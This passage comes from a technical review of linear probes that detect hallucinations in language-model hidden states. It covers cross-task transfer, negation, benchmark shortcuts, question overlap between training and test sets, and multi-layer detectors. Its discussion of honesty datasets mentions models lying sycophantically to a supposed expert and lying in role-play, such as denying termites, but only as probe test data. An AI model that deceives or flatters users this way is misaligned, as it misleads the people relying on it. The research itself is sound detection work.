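The same example shows how two probes can differ even when correctness has the same effect in both tasks. Suppose that in a second task, the first number again rises for wrong answers, but the unwanted variation is in the third number instead of the second. The best probe for the first task subtracts the second number, giving weights of (1, −1, 0), and the best probe for the second task subtracts the third, giving (1, 0, −1). The cosine between these weights is only 0.5. In a related objection, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues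 (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure because it ignores how much the hidden states vary in each direction.

This can't be the whole explanation, since mean-shift directions also differ between datasets. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the cosines between directions from different datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 and averaged 0.12. That is about nine times the figure for random directions, but too low for much transfer in the simple model. Across six combinations of training and test dataset, the cosine correlated at 0.86 with AUROC on the test dataset.

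The paper attributes the low cosines to different types of hallucination. As evidence, it reports that two halves of TruthfulQA, with different categories of question, had mean-shift directions with a cosine of 0.85. It argues that hallucinations within one dataset are of similar types and so share a direction, though it acknowledges that features of the datasets may also contribute. But both halves have the same format, labelling rule and writing style. A mean shift that came mostly from these features would also be similar in the two halves and different in another dataset, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

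A small test in the same paper kept the questions and the model fixed but changed who wrote the answers. It used 817 examples from TruthfulQA and the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained and tested on supplied answers scored 0.943. But the mean-shift direction from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, and its cosine with the direction for those answers was −0.095. The two directions were thus about as unrelated as directions from different datasets, although the task and questions were the same. A low cosine between two datasets is therefore not enough to show that each kind of task has its own correctness signal.

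## The view that tasks share part of a correctness signal

Low cosines and failed transfers would also occur if each task's correctness signal had one part shared by all tasks and another specific to that task. A probe trained on one task would learn a mixture of the two, because both correlate with correctness in its training data. It would transfer well to tasks where the shared part is large and badly to others. The simplest worked-out example is the failure of probes on negated statements.

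### Why a probe reverses when "not" appears

*Truth is Universal* studied simple statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, together with their negated versions. Llama-3-8B read each statement, and the researchers took the hidden state at the final full stop after layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. They approximated each hidden state as

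h ≈ μ + τg + τpq

Here μ is the average hidden state for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The researchers fitted the vectors g and q by least squares. In affirmative statements, both g and q point from false to true. In negated statements, g still does, but q points from true to false.

The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is not in Germany". So q reflects whether the city is in the country, while g reflects whether the sentence is true.

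In affirmative statements p is always +1, so the averages for true and false statements differ by 2(g + q), and a probe trained only on these has no way to tell g from q. In negated statements the averages differ by 2(g − q). If the probe points along g + q, its ranking of negated statements depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

The probe still ranks negated statements correctly when g is longer than q, but does no better than chance when the two are equally long. When q is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly did.

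Training on both kinds of statement separates g from q. The paper's classifier uses the position along g, corrected for negation and statement length. It was 93.9% accurate on topics left out of training, but ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture reached 94.5%, so most of the improvement came from the new training data. The classifier did better than logistic regression on new kinds of text. It scored 75% against 70% on statements joined with "and" or "or", and 95% against 79% on 104 clearly true or clearly false replies that the model itself wrote in role-play scenarios.

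However, the role-play result concerns lies. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent and denies that a house has termites, although the prompt states that it does. The correct information is in the prompt, whereas a model that gets a trivia question wrong may have no correct answer stored anywhere.

The same paper found a signal specific to one topic. After the researchers removed both g and q from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities.

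### The same test at other layers

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, measuring how much of the truth-related variation lies along each direction. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of this variation and g for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer *Truth is Universal* had used, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, g accounted for more than q, whose share was falling.

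These shares roughly track |q|² and |g|², so the formula above explains why their probes gave reversed rankings in early layers and correct ones in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth in language models. The objection is sound, but it strengthens the case for a shared signal, because by the middle layers one direction works for both kinds of statement.

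The wording of the prompt also changes how much of the correctness signal tasks share. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" Probes trained on the two versions had low cosine similarity, although probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when the statements were bare, but almost perfectly when the question was added. Adding random words of the same length instead didn't change the layers at which the signal appeared, so the extra tokens alone can't explain the shift. In the Gemma models, transfer improved between other pairs of tasks, so it is hard to draw a general rule.

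Some transfers failed under every prompt. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three, and one trained on counting among two cities scored about 0.6 on counting among five. But even a probe trained on the five-city task reached only about 0.75, so most of the drop from near-perfect scores comes from a weak signal in the harder task. If the model hasn't computed the count, its hidden states contain little that any linear probe could detect.

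### Stronger models and new formats

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the language model, not the probe, caused the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its chat version. In the stronger models, simple probes did about as well as a small neural network.

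Success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is anything better than chance. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, in the middle of the transition that Poulis and colleagues later described. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how far through this transition each model was at its chosen layer.

Their tests on questions are more relevant to hallucination. They trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for two sets of questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they supplied one correct and one wrong answer to each question. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model. The probes transferred to both, and generally did better when the prompt contained example questions with answers. On MMLU, making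 three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference, so the probes seem to have responded to the final answer and not to errors earlier in the prompt.

On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is hard to explain if the two tasks have wholly separate correctness signals. It doesn't show that simple statements are sufficient training data, though, because the MMLU probes were trained on only about 2,000 questions, spread over many subjects.

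Bao and colleagues used a probe as a filter, keeping only the TriviaQA answers it rated more likely true than false. The filter kept 80.3% of all answers and raised the share of correct ones from 55.3% to 64.1%. These figures imply that it kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. So a probe trained on supplied statements helped identify which of the model's own answers were correct, unlike the mean-shift direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers.

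### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues make the fullest case that shared and specific signals coexist. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a language model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work for all kinds of truth to those that work for a single kind.

The study's datasets cover five kinds of truth. Four consist of paired true and false claims: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. The fifth consists of moral judgements about described actions. Llama-3.3-70B processed the texts as if they were its own replies, and the probes used the layer 33 hidden state averaged over each reply's tokens.

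Two further datasets test honesty. In the one for sycophantic lying, the model answered a science question, then a supposed expert who favoured a different answer asked the same question. Switching to the expert's answer counted as a lie. In the other, the user prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they went against the user's request.

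Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds of truth, for example scoring 0.99 from definitions to facts about the world. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe for transfer among these kinds, which somewhat favours these transfer scores. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on the two honesty datasets. A probe trained on the dishonest-role data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score that far below chance means the probe carried over some information about truth with the sign reversed, as expected from its labels.

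A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues infer that general directions exist even where transfer between two domains fails. This may not follow, because every domain was in the training data and a probe can add up several separate signals, as a combined probe did in Azizian and colleagues' experiment. A direction that tracked only truth couldn't have done well on every domain, because truth is labelled the opposite way in the dishonest-role data. The combined probe must have used either something that depends on context, such as whether a reply is honest given the request, or a sum of narrower signals.

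To separate the directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions worked across all domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. They then removed directions that only some domains shared and trained probes on single domains. These single-domain probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

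A second experiment erased the linear information about one kind of truth and retrained probes on the rest. Those probes stayed accurate on their own domains and fell to chance on the erased one, which the method practically guarantees. They also still transferred to some of the other domains and failed on others, which the method does not guarantee. When Ying and colleagues fitted these results with as few groups of shared directions as possible, the largest groups were each shared by three to six domains. Overlapping local signals matter more in that fit than one universal signal.

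The high accuracy of the single-domain probes doesn't show what they detect. A language model wrote most of the claims and the false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced misleading features. If the model wrote false claims about fiction in a distinctive way, a probe could detect that and appear to have found a truth direction specific to fiction.

### What the weighted cosine explains

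In place of the ordinary cosine, Ying and colleagues use one that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cosΣ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. Suppose the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the hidden states have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.98, because the second coordinate varies too little to have much effect on either probe's score.

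Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But the weighted cosine is by definition the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe separates correct from wrong answers, another with nearly the same scores will too. The 98% therefore shows that probes can behave alike despite a low ordinary cosine, but it does little to explain why two tasks share a signal. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe already trained on the new task. Azizian and colleagues measured transfer directly and found it poor, and the weighted cosine result doesn't change that finding.

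Training can change how much of the correctness signal tasks share. Probes trained on the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In Qwen models, the probes' alignment shifted in the same way only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

Ying and colleagues also added the directions to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed factual questions, to test whether the directions influence its answers. The effects were small. Directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. One explanation they suggest is that the general direction is only a sum of narrower directions, and that the model uses the narrower ones.

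### From invented names to wrong sums

Apart from Bao and colleagues' trivia test, most of this evidence comes from supplied statements or deliberate lies. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tests ordinary errors in long answers. The researchers asked models for detailed responses on subjects such as science, law and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation as supported or not, and anything it couldn't verify counted as a hallucination. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them.

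The probe scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. The training data also included TriviaQA answers, but no mathematics and none of the medical prompts in HealthBench. The table gives AUROC for the two held-out datasets and for LongFact, which resembles the training data. Semantic entropy, one of the comparison methods, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens it wrote.

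| Detector | LongFact, Llama 70B | HealthBench, Llama 70B | Mathematics, Llama 70B | Mathematics, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.845 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.885 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.793 | 0.852 |
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.780 | 0.714 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.90 against 0.71, uses the probe with adapters, which are small trained additions to the language model's layers that change the hidden states the probe reads. The linear probe on the unmodified model scores 0.87, still far above semantic entropy on long answers.

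The mathematics result is the most surprising, because the probe had learned to detect invented entities and these problems contain none. Mrykhin and Malykh, by contrast, found near-chance transfer between trivia, medicine and mathematics. The larger and far more varied training data used here may explain some of the difference. Solution length may also contribute. A solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so a longer solution has more chances to score high, and wrong solutions may tend to be longer.

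Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. On TriviaQA, linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes when tested on long answers, however many training examples they had. Long answers contain many kinds of claim, which may make it harder for a probe to rely on a feature of just one kind.

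### Shared truth or shared uncertainty

A probe that detected only the model's uncertainty could transfer from invented names to mathematics, because a model is uncertain both when it makes up a citation and when it loses track of a calculation. Semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty and needs no training on either task, slightly beat the linear probe on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The probe's mathematics score on that model can therefore be explained without a signal of truth.

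The wide gap between probes and semantic entropy on long answers is better evidence that probes detect more than uncertainty, but it isn't decisive. Semantic entropy was designed for short answers, and the researchers had to adapt it for long ones. Hidden states may also hold a better measure of uncertainty than the spread of a few samples does.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that the shared signal is uncertainty, or something close to it. The paper separates errors based on what a model associates with the subject from errors without that basis. In every setting that bears on this claim, detectors had a significantly higher AUROC on the second kind. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Many tasks could share a recall signal, but it could still miss a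 false answer that the model recalls as readily as a fact.

Such errors may become a larger share of the total. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes that as models admit more often that they don't know, most of the remaining errors are confident ones, which measures of output uncertainty are least able to detect.

Negated statements are the best evidence that uncertainty or familiarity doesn't fully explain the shared signal. A signal that tracked only how closely two things are associated would rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Germany", but g ranks the true statement higher. However, this evidence comes from facts the model knows, in sentences it didn't write. To show that tasks share a signal of truth in a model's own errors, a probe would have to transfer between tasks and still separate right from wrong answers given with similar confidence. *Confidently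 Wrong* (2026) groups answers by confidence, but only within financial question answering.

### How large the shared part would have to be

Ying and colleagues accept that much of the correctness signal is specific to each task, and Azizian and colleagues could accept that some of it is shared. They disagree about how large the shared part is and whether a probe can isolate it without labels from the new task.

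The simple model from the previous section makes this concrete. Suppose the line between the centres of the wrong and correct clouds has a shared part and a part specific to the task, all of these parts are perpendicular, and f is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. The cosine between two tasks' directions is then f. A probe trained on K tasks averages their directions, which shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared one, and its cosine with a new task is

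f / √(f + (1 − f)/K)

As the number of tasks grows, this approaches √f, the value for a probe that has isolated the shared part. The table gives the AUROC on a new task, assuming a probe trained on that task itself would score 0.92.

| Shared fraction f | Trained on one task | Trained on six tasks | Shared part isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
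| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The first row uses the average cosine between datasets in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. If that figure is typical, a shared signal exists, but even a detector that isolated it perfectly would be weak. If f is nearer 0.8, a probe trained on one task is already good enough. In practice, a wider choice of training tasks helps most in the middle row's case. Liu, Chen and colleagues took this approach with more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

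These numbers are only a guide, because real hidden states vary more in some directions than others. But whatever the exact numbers, training a probe on a single task doesn't favour the shared part of the signal, just as training earlier probes on affirmative statements didn't favour g over q. Researchers could solve that earlier problem by adding negated statements because they knew which feature to vary. Nobody has a comparable list of the other features that differ between a trivia question and a medical summary.

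## The view that probes learn features of the benchmark

Some differences between datasets come from how researchers built them. For example, a benchmark might combine a task that produces many errors with others that produce few, or take its correct answers from people and its wrong ones from a chatbot. A probe could then learn to recognise the task or the writing style, which would explain both its high score on that benchmark and its low scores on datasets without the same cue.

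On this view, a probe's high score on its own task is misleading, because the probe has only learned a cue and users can't rely on it even there. If each task had its own correctness signal, the probe could be detecting that signal, and users could rely on it for that task.

### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues found such a cue in RAGTruth, the benchmark on which ReDeEP got its best-known results. Its three tasks are answering questions from a text, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. For Llama-2-7B, human annotators found unsupported content in 86% of the business descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. The business prompts are also easy to recognise because their data are in JSON, which is full of brackets and field names. A linear probe on the model's last layer identified them perfectly.

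The researchers then tried a rule that ignores the response and flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to the published scores of 0.733 for ReDeEP and 0.704 for SAPLMA. In the test set, 82% of business descriptions and about 34% of the other responses were hallucinations. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule flags 54% of hallucinations and leaves 88% of supported responses unflagged. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two shares, which gives 0.71.

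The table shows how three detectors did on Llama-2-7B's responses when Dubanowska and colleagues separated the tasks.

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

All three did better on the combined data than on any single task, because ranking business descriptions above everything else also raises the combined score. ReDeEP did worse than chance on the business descriptions alone. The linear probe did modestly better than chance on every task, which the JSON shortcut can't explain.

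When the researchers moved the detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, the linear probe scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and SAPLMA 0.55. A probe that had learned to detect JSON would fail this way, since SQuAD's prompts all have the same format. But a linear probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, where detecting JSON doesn't help, also scored 0.51. Labelling differences may have contributed to the drop, because people marked unsupported content in RAGTruth, whereas another language model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers.

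Linear probes also scored only 0.45 to 0.56 when tested on a RAGTruth task they weren't trained on. At the layers used for this test, however, they scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, so they performed poorly even without a change of task. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method they analysed performs close to chance on new data. That is mostly accurate, although SAPLMA trained on summaries scored 0.65 on business descriptions.

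### Benchmarks that reveal the label

The wording of supplied answers can also reveal the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets. For four of the datasets, they put both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the model's input. They describe the responses in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

To measure how much the wording reveals, they used a baseline that compares the words in the hallucinated and reference answers, without access to the language model. The table compares this baseline with two probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One is SAPLMA, here a linear probe on a single layer. The other, which the paper calls DRIFT, is a linear probe on the differences between hidden states at four layers. It is not Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector of the same name.

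| Dataset | Supplied answers in the input | Text baseline | SAPLMA | Layer-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The clearest evidence of inflated scores comes from HaluEval. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's study, the layer-difference probe scored 0.96 on the benchmark's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. Aiersilan also used the supplied answers, and every probe in that study scored at least 0.997. Such near-perfect scores are a reason to suspect that the probes are detecting a cue in the text, though only a text classifier tested on the same examples could confirm this.

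A leak doesn't always raise a probe's score, since SAPLMA did little better than chance on HaluEval, MedHallu and the legal questions. The baseline scores also need some caution because the published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the baseline ranks the wrong answer against the correct one.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and the layer-difference probe are the only consistently reliable detectors they tested. On HaluBench, both averaged 0.88 across twelve models. The text baseline scored 0.77, so wording could account for much of this, although a figure in the paper shows the baseline at about 0.50. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.71, above the text baseline, and the layer-difference probe averaged 0.67, below it.

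Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe RAGTruth as unsolved and say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their own results include a score of 0.78 for a method that compares ten sampled responses. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe also found a signal within each RAGTruth task. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only 500 RAGTruth responses, and used about 400 for training. Llama-3.3-70B isn't one of the six models whose responses RAGTruth contains, so it presumably read text that other models wrote. The poor scores may therefore be due to a small, difficult test rather than the absence of any signal.

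Their transfer results don't fit a simple division between leaky and clean benchmarks either. They report that the layer-difference probe transfers within each type of dataset but not between types. Yet its best transfer score, 0.725, was from HaluEval, which includes supplied answers in its inputs, to HaluBench, which doesn't. It scored 0.307 from RAGTruth to HaluBench, although neither includes supplied answers.

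### The same question in training and test data

Even a well-designed benchmark can produce inflated scores if researchers split sampled answers at random, without keeping all the answers to a question together.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured the effect on four question-answering datasets. They sampled ten answers per question and counted an answer as correct if either of two automatic measures rated it similar enough to the reference answers. Suppose each answer has a 75% chance of going into the training set. The chance that a question's ten answers end up on both sides is

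1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

In their data, between 93% and 96% of the questions eligible for training appeared on both sides.

They then ran the same detectors with all ten answers to a question kept together. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and on TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions about passages. HARP uses part of the final layer's hidden states, while ACT-ViT and LOTUS, Sharma and colleagues' own method, use hidden states from many layers and tokens.

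| Detector | Natural Questions, with overlap | Natural Questions, without | TyDiQA-GP, with overlap | TyDiQA-GP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.918 | 0.799 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| LOTUS | 0.911 | 0.793 | 0.947 | 0.879 |

Overlap can also change how detectors compare. On Natural Questions, LOTUS beats ACT-ViT by 0.08 with overlap but by only 0.002 without it. The released code for HARP splits the data by answer, and Sharma and colleagues report that ACT-ViT's code does something similar. Published scores based on that code may therefore be too high.

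Answers to the same question share a prompt and often much of their wording, so a detector can learn whether the model usually answers each question correctly. In addition, answers to questions that the model never got right appeared only in the test set. When other questions appeared in both sets, a detector could therefore score higher by recognising the ones it had seen in training.

This error can make transfer look worse than it is. HARP scores 0.68 on new questions from Natural Questions. If a researcher reported 0.81 for that dataset and then found 0.68 on another, the drop would wrongly look like a failure to transfer.

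### Recognising hard questions

Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split doesn't stop a probe from recognising hard questions in general. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two questions, and nine of its answers to question A and one of its answers to question B are wrong. A detector gives every answer to A a score of 0.8 and every answer to B 0.2.

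There are ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, which make 100 pairs. The detector ranks the pairs as follows:

| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | To B | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order | 81 |
| To A | To A | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| To B | To B | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| To B | To A | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is 90/100, or 0.90. The within-question AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both answers are to the same question, and it is 0.50 because all 18 are ties. The detector's scores therefore separate the harder question from the easier one without separating wrong answers from correct answers to the same question.

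Recognising hard questions is still useful for deciding when to check an answer, but what makes a question hard for a given model can depend on the dataset. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several cues that vary in this way. A model may be much better at one subject than another, and it can guess the answer to a two-choice question. Some datasets also have incomplete reference answers. If "physics" is the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field, any other correct answer is labelled a hallucination, so a probe may learn which subjects have this problem.

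Seo and colleagues measured how much such cues could contribute by using a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store much knowledge about the world. They trained a classifier on the encoder's representation of each question to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier scored between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, with no information from Llama except the labels.

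They then removed some of the cues by leaving out two-choice questions or by using different subjects for training and testing. The table compares the text encoder with a small neural network that read Llama's hidden state just before the answer.

| Dataset and control | Text encoder, before | Hidden-state probe, before | Text encoder, after | Hidden-state probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
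| Mintaka, new subjects and no two-choice questions | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers), new subjects | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The probe lost accuracy on all three datasets but remained more accurate than the text encoder, so the hidden states contained some information about what this particular model knew. After the control, the probe's lead rose from 0.06 to 0.13 on ParaRel but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Explain.

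In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state probe beat the best baseline built from the prompt and the question's difficulty category by only 2.4 percentage points overall. On obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. The scores varied by 3 to 6 points between splits of the data, so the probe had no clear advantage.

Probes that read the answer have more information to use. The table gives pooled and within-question AUROC from Sharma and colleagues, measured with no questions shared between the training and test sets.

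| Model and dataset | HARP, pooled | HARP, within | ACT-ViT, pooled | ACT-ViT, within | LOTUS, pooled | LOTUS, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

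All the within-question scores are well above 0.5, so none of these detectors relies only on the question. On TruthfulQA, part of each pooled score seems to come from recognising hard questions, especially for HARP. On TyDiQA-GP, where the passage contains the answer, the pooled and within-question scores are nearly equal.

Within-question AUROC doesn't control for cues in the answers. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its correct answers to the same question, a probe that detected only length would still score above 0.5. The measure also leaves out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

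### Unfamiliar wording

The language model, rather than the probe, could also be the reason a signal is limited to benchmark-like text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed how true and false statements were written while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. They didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but have unusual enough wording.

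They trained a new probe on each altered version of the text, so a lower score meant that the new probe found less information in the hidden states, not that an old probe had failed to transfer. Before any changes, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Their scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation also lowered the scores, even though the translated text was about as predictable as the original.

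Scores fell on all four datasets, and the decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that the model could answer correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles its training text. Some of the decline may have a simpler cause, since typos can make a name unrecognisable and translation software makes mistakes. The result is also weaker evidence about answers that models write themselves, which rarely contain typos.

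Negation was an exception. A small neural network trained on negated statements did about as well as one trained on the originals. This suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements because of their training data, and that the hidden states still contained the information the probes needed.

### Which failures benchmark cues explain

Answer length is one of the simplest cues, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* tested it on supplied answers. A detector using only length scored 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on conversations from HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, another set of conversations. The hidden-state probes scored at least 0.34 higher on each dataset, so length can't account for their success.

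That comparison doesn't rule out other differences in wording, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text baseline suggests these are a bigger problem. Overlap between the questions in the training and test sets may also have raised the probes' scores. The TruthfulQA test used 4,135 examples, about five for each question in the benchmark. The researchers balanced correct and wrong answers across the two sets, but that alone doesn't keep all the answers to a question in the same set.

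Cues are a good explanation when performance drops although the task stays the same. For example, the mean-shift direction derived from supplied TruthfulQA answers did no better than chance on the model's own answers to the same questions. A difference in style between supplied and generated answers could explain that result, but a separate signal for each kind of task can't. Cues in TriviaQA could also explain part of the drop when Bhandari and colleagues moved their probe to PopQA, although their labelling rule may have contributed.

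Cues do not easily explain why some probes transfer between very different datasets. Probes trained to detect invented names and citations also worked on mathematical solutions, and Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, helped to filter a model's own trivia answers. A feature specific to one benchmark would not carry over in this way, although a cue such as solution length might do so by chance.

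Benchmark cues also cannot explain low scores on tasks where even a probe trained on the task does badly, such as Poulis and colleagues' five-city counting task.

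## Whether reading many layers and tokens improves transfer

A probe on a single hidden state may fail on a new task because the useful information is at a different layer or token. Several newer detectors therefore read many hidden states at once. There is good evidence that this spares users from having to choose a layer and token, but little evidence that it helps detectors work on tasks they weren't trained on, partly because most tests of these detectors use the same dataset for training and testing.

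### How the detectors combine hidden states

The simplest design is LayerMix, from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, which averages five linear probes that read the same token at different layers. It first trains a probe at every layer and estimates its AUROC by cross-validation. This means training on four-fifths of the training data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has served as the test. LayerMix keeps the five best layers, retrains their probes on all the training data and averages their outputs:

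p(wrong) = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

The five layers usually form a continuous band. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, they were layers 17 to 21.

LayerMix gives its five layers equal weight for every answer. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, a method whose layer weights depend on the answer. CLAP takes the hidden state of the last generated token at every layer and reduces each one to 128 numbers. It then passes the results, with one extra learned vector, through a small transformer, which processes the layers as a language model processes the words in a sentence. The extra vector collects information from the layers, and a linear classifier turns it into a score.

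Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, combine tokens instead of layers. Their probe works before the model answers and reads every token of the prompt at one layer. It compares each hidden state hⱼ with a learned vector q and takes a weighted average:

h = Σ αⱼhⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

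If a prompt had two tokens, with q · h equal to 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. A linear probe then takes h as input.

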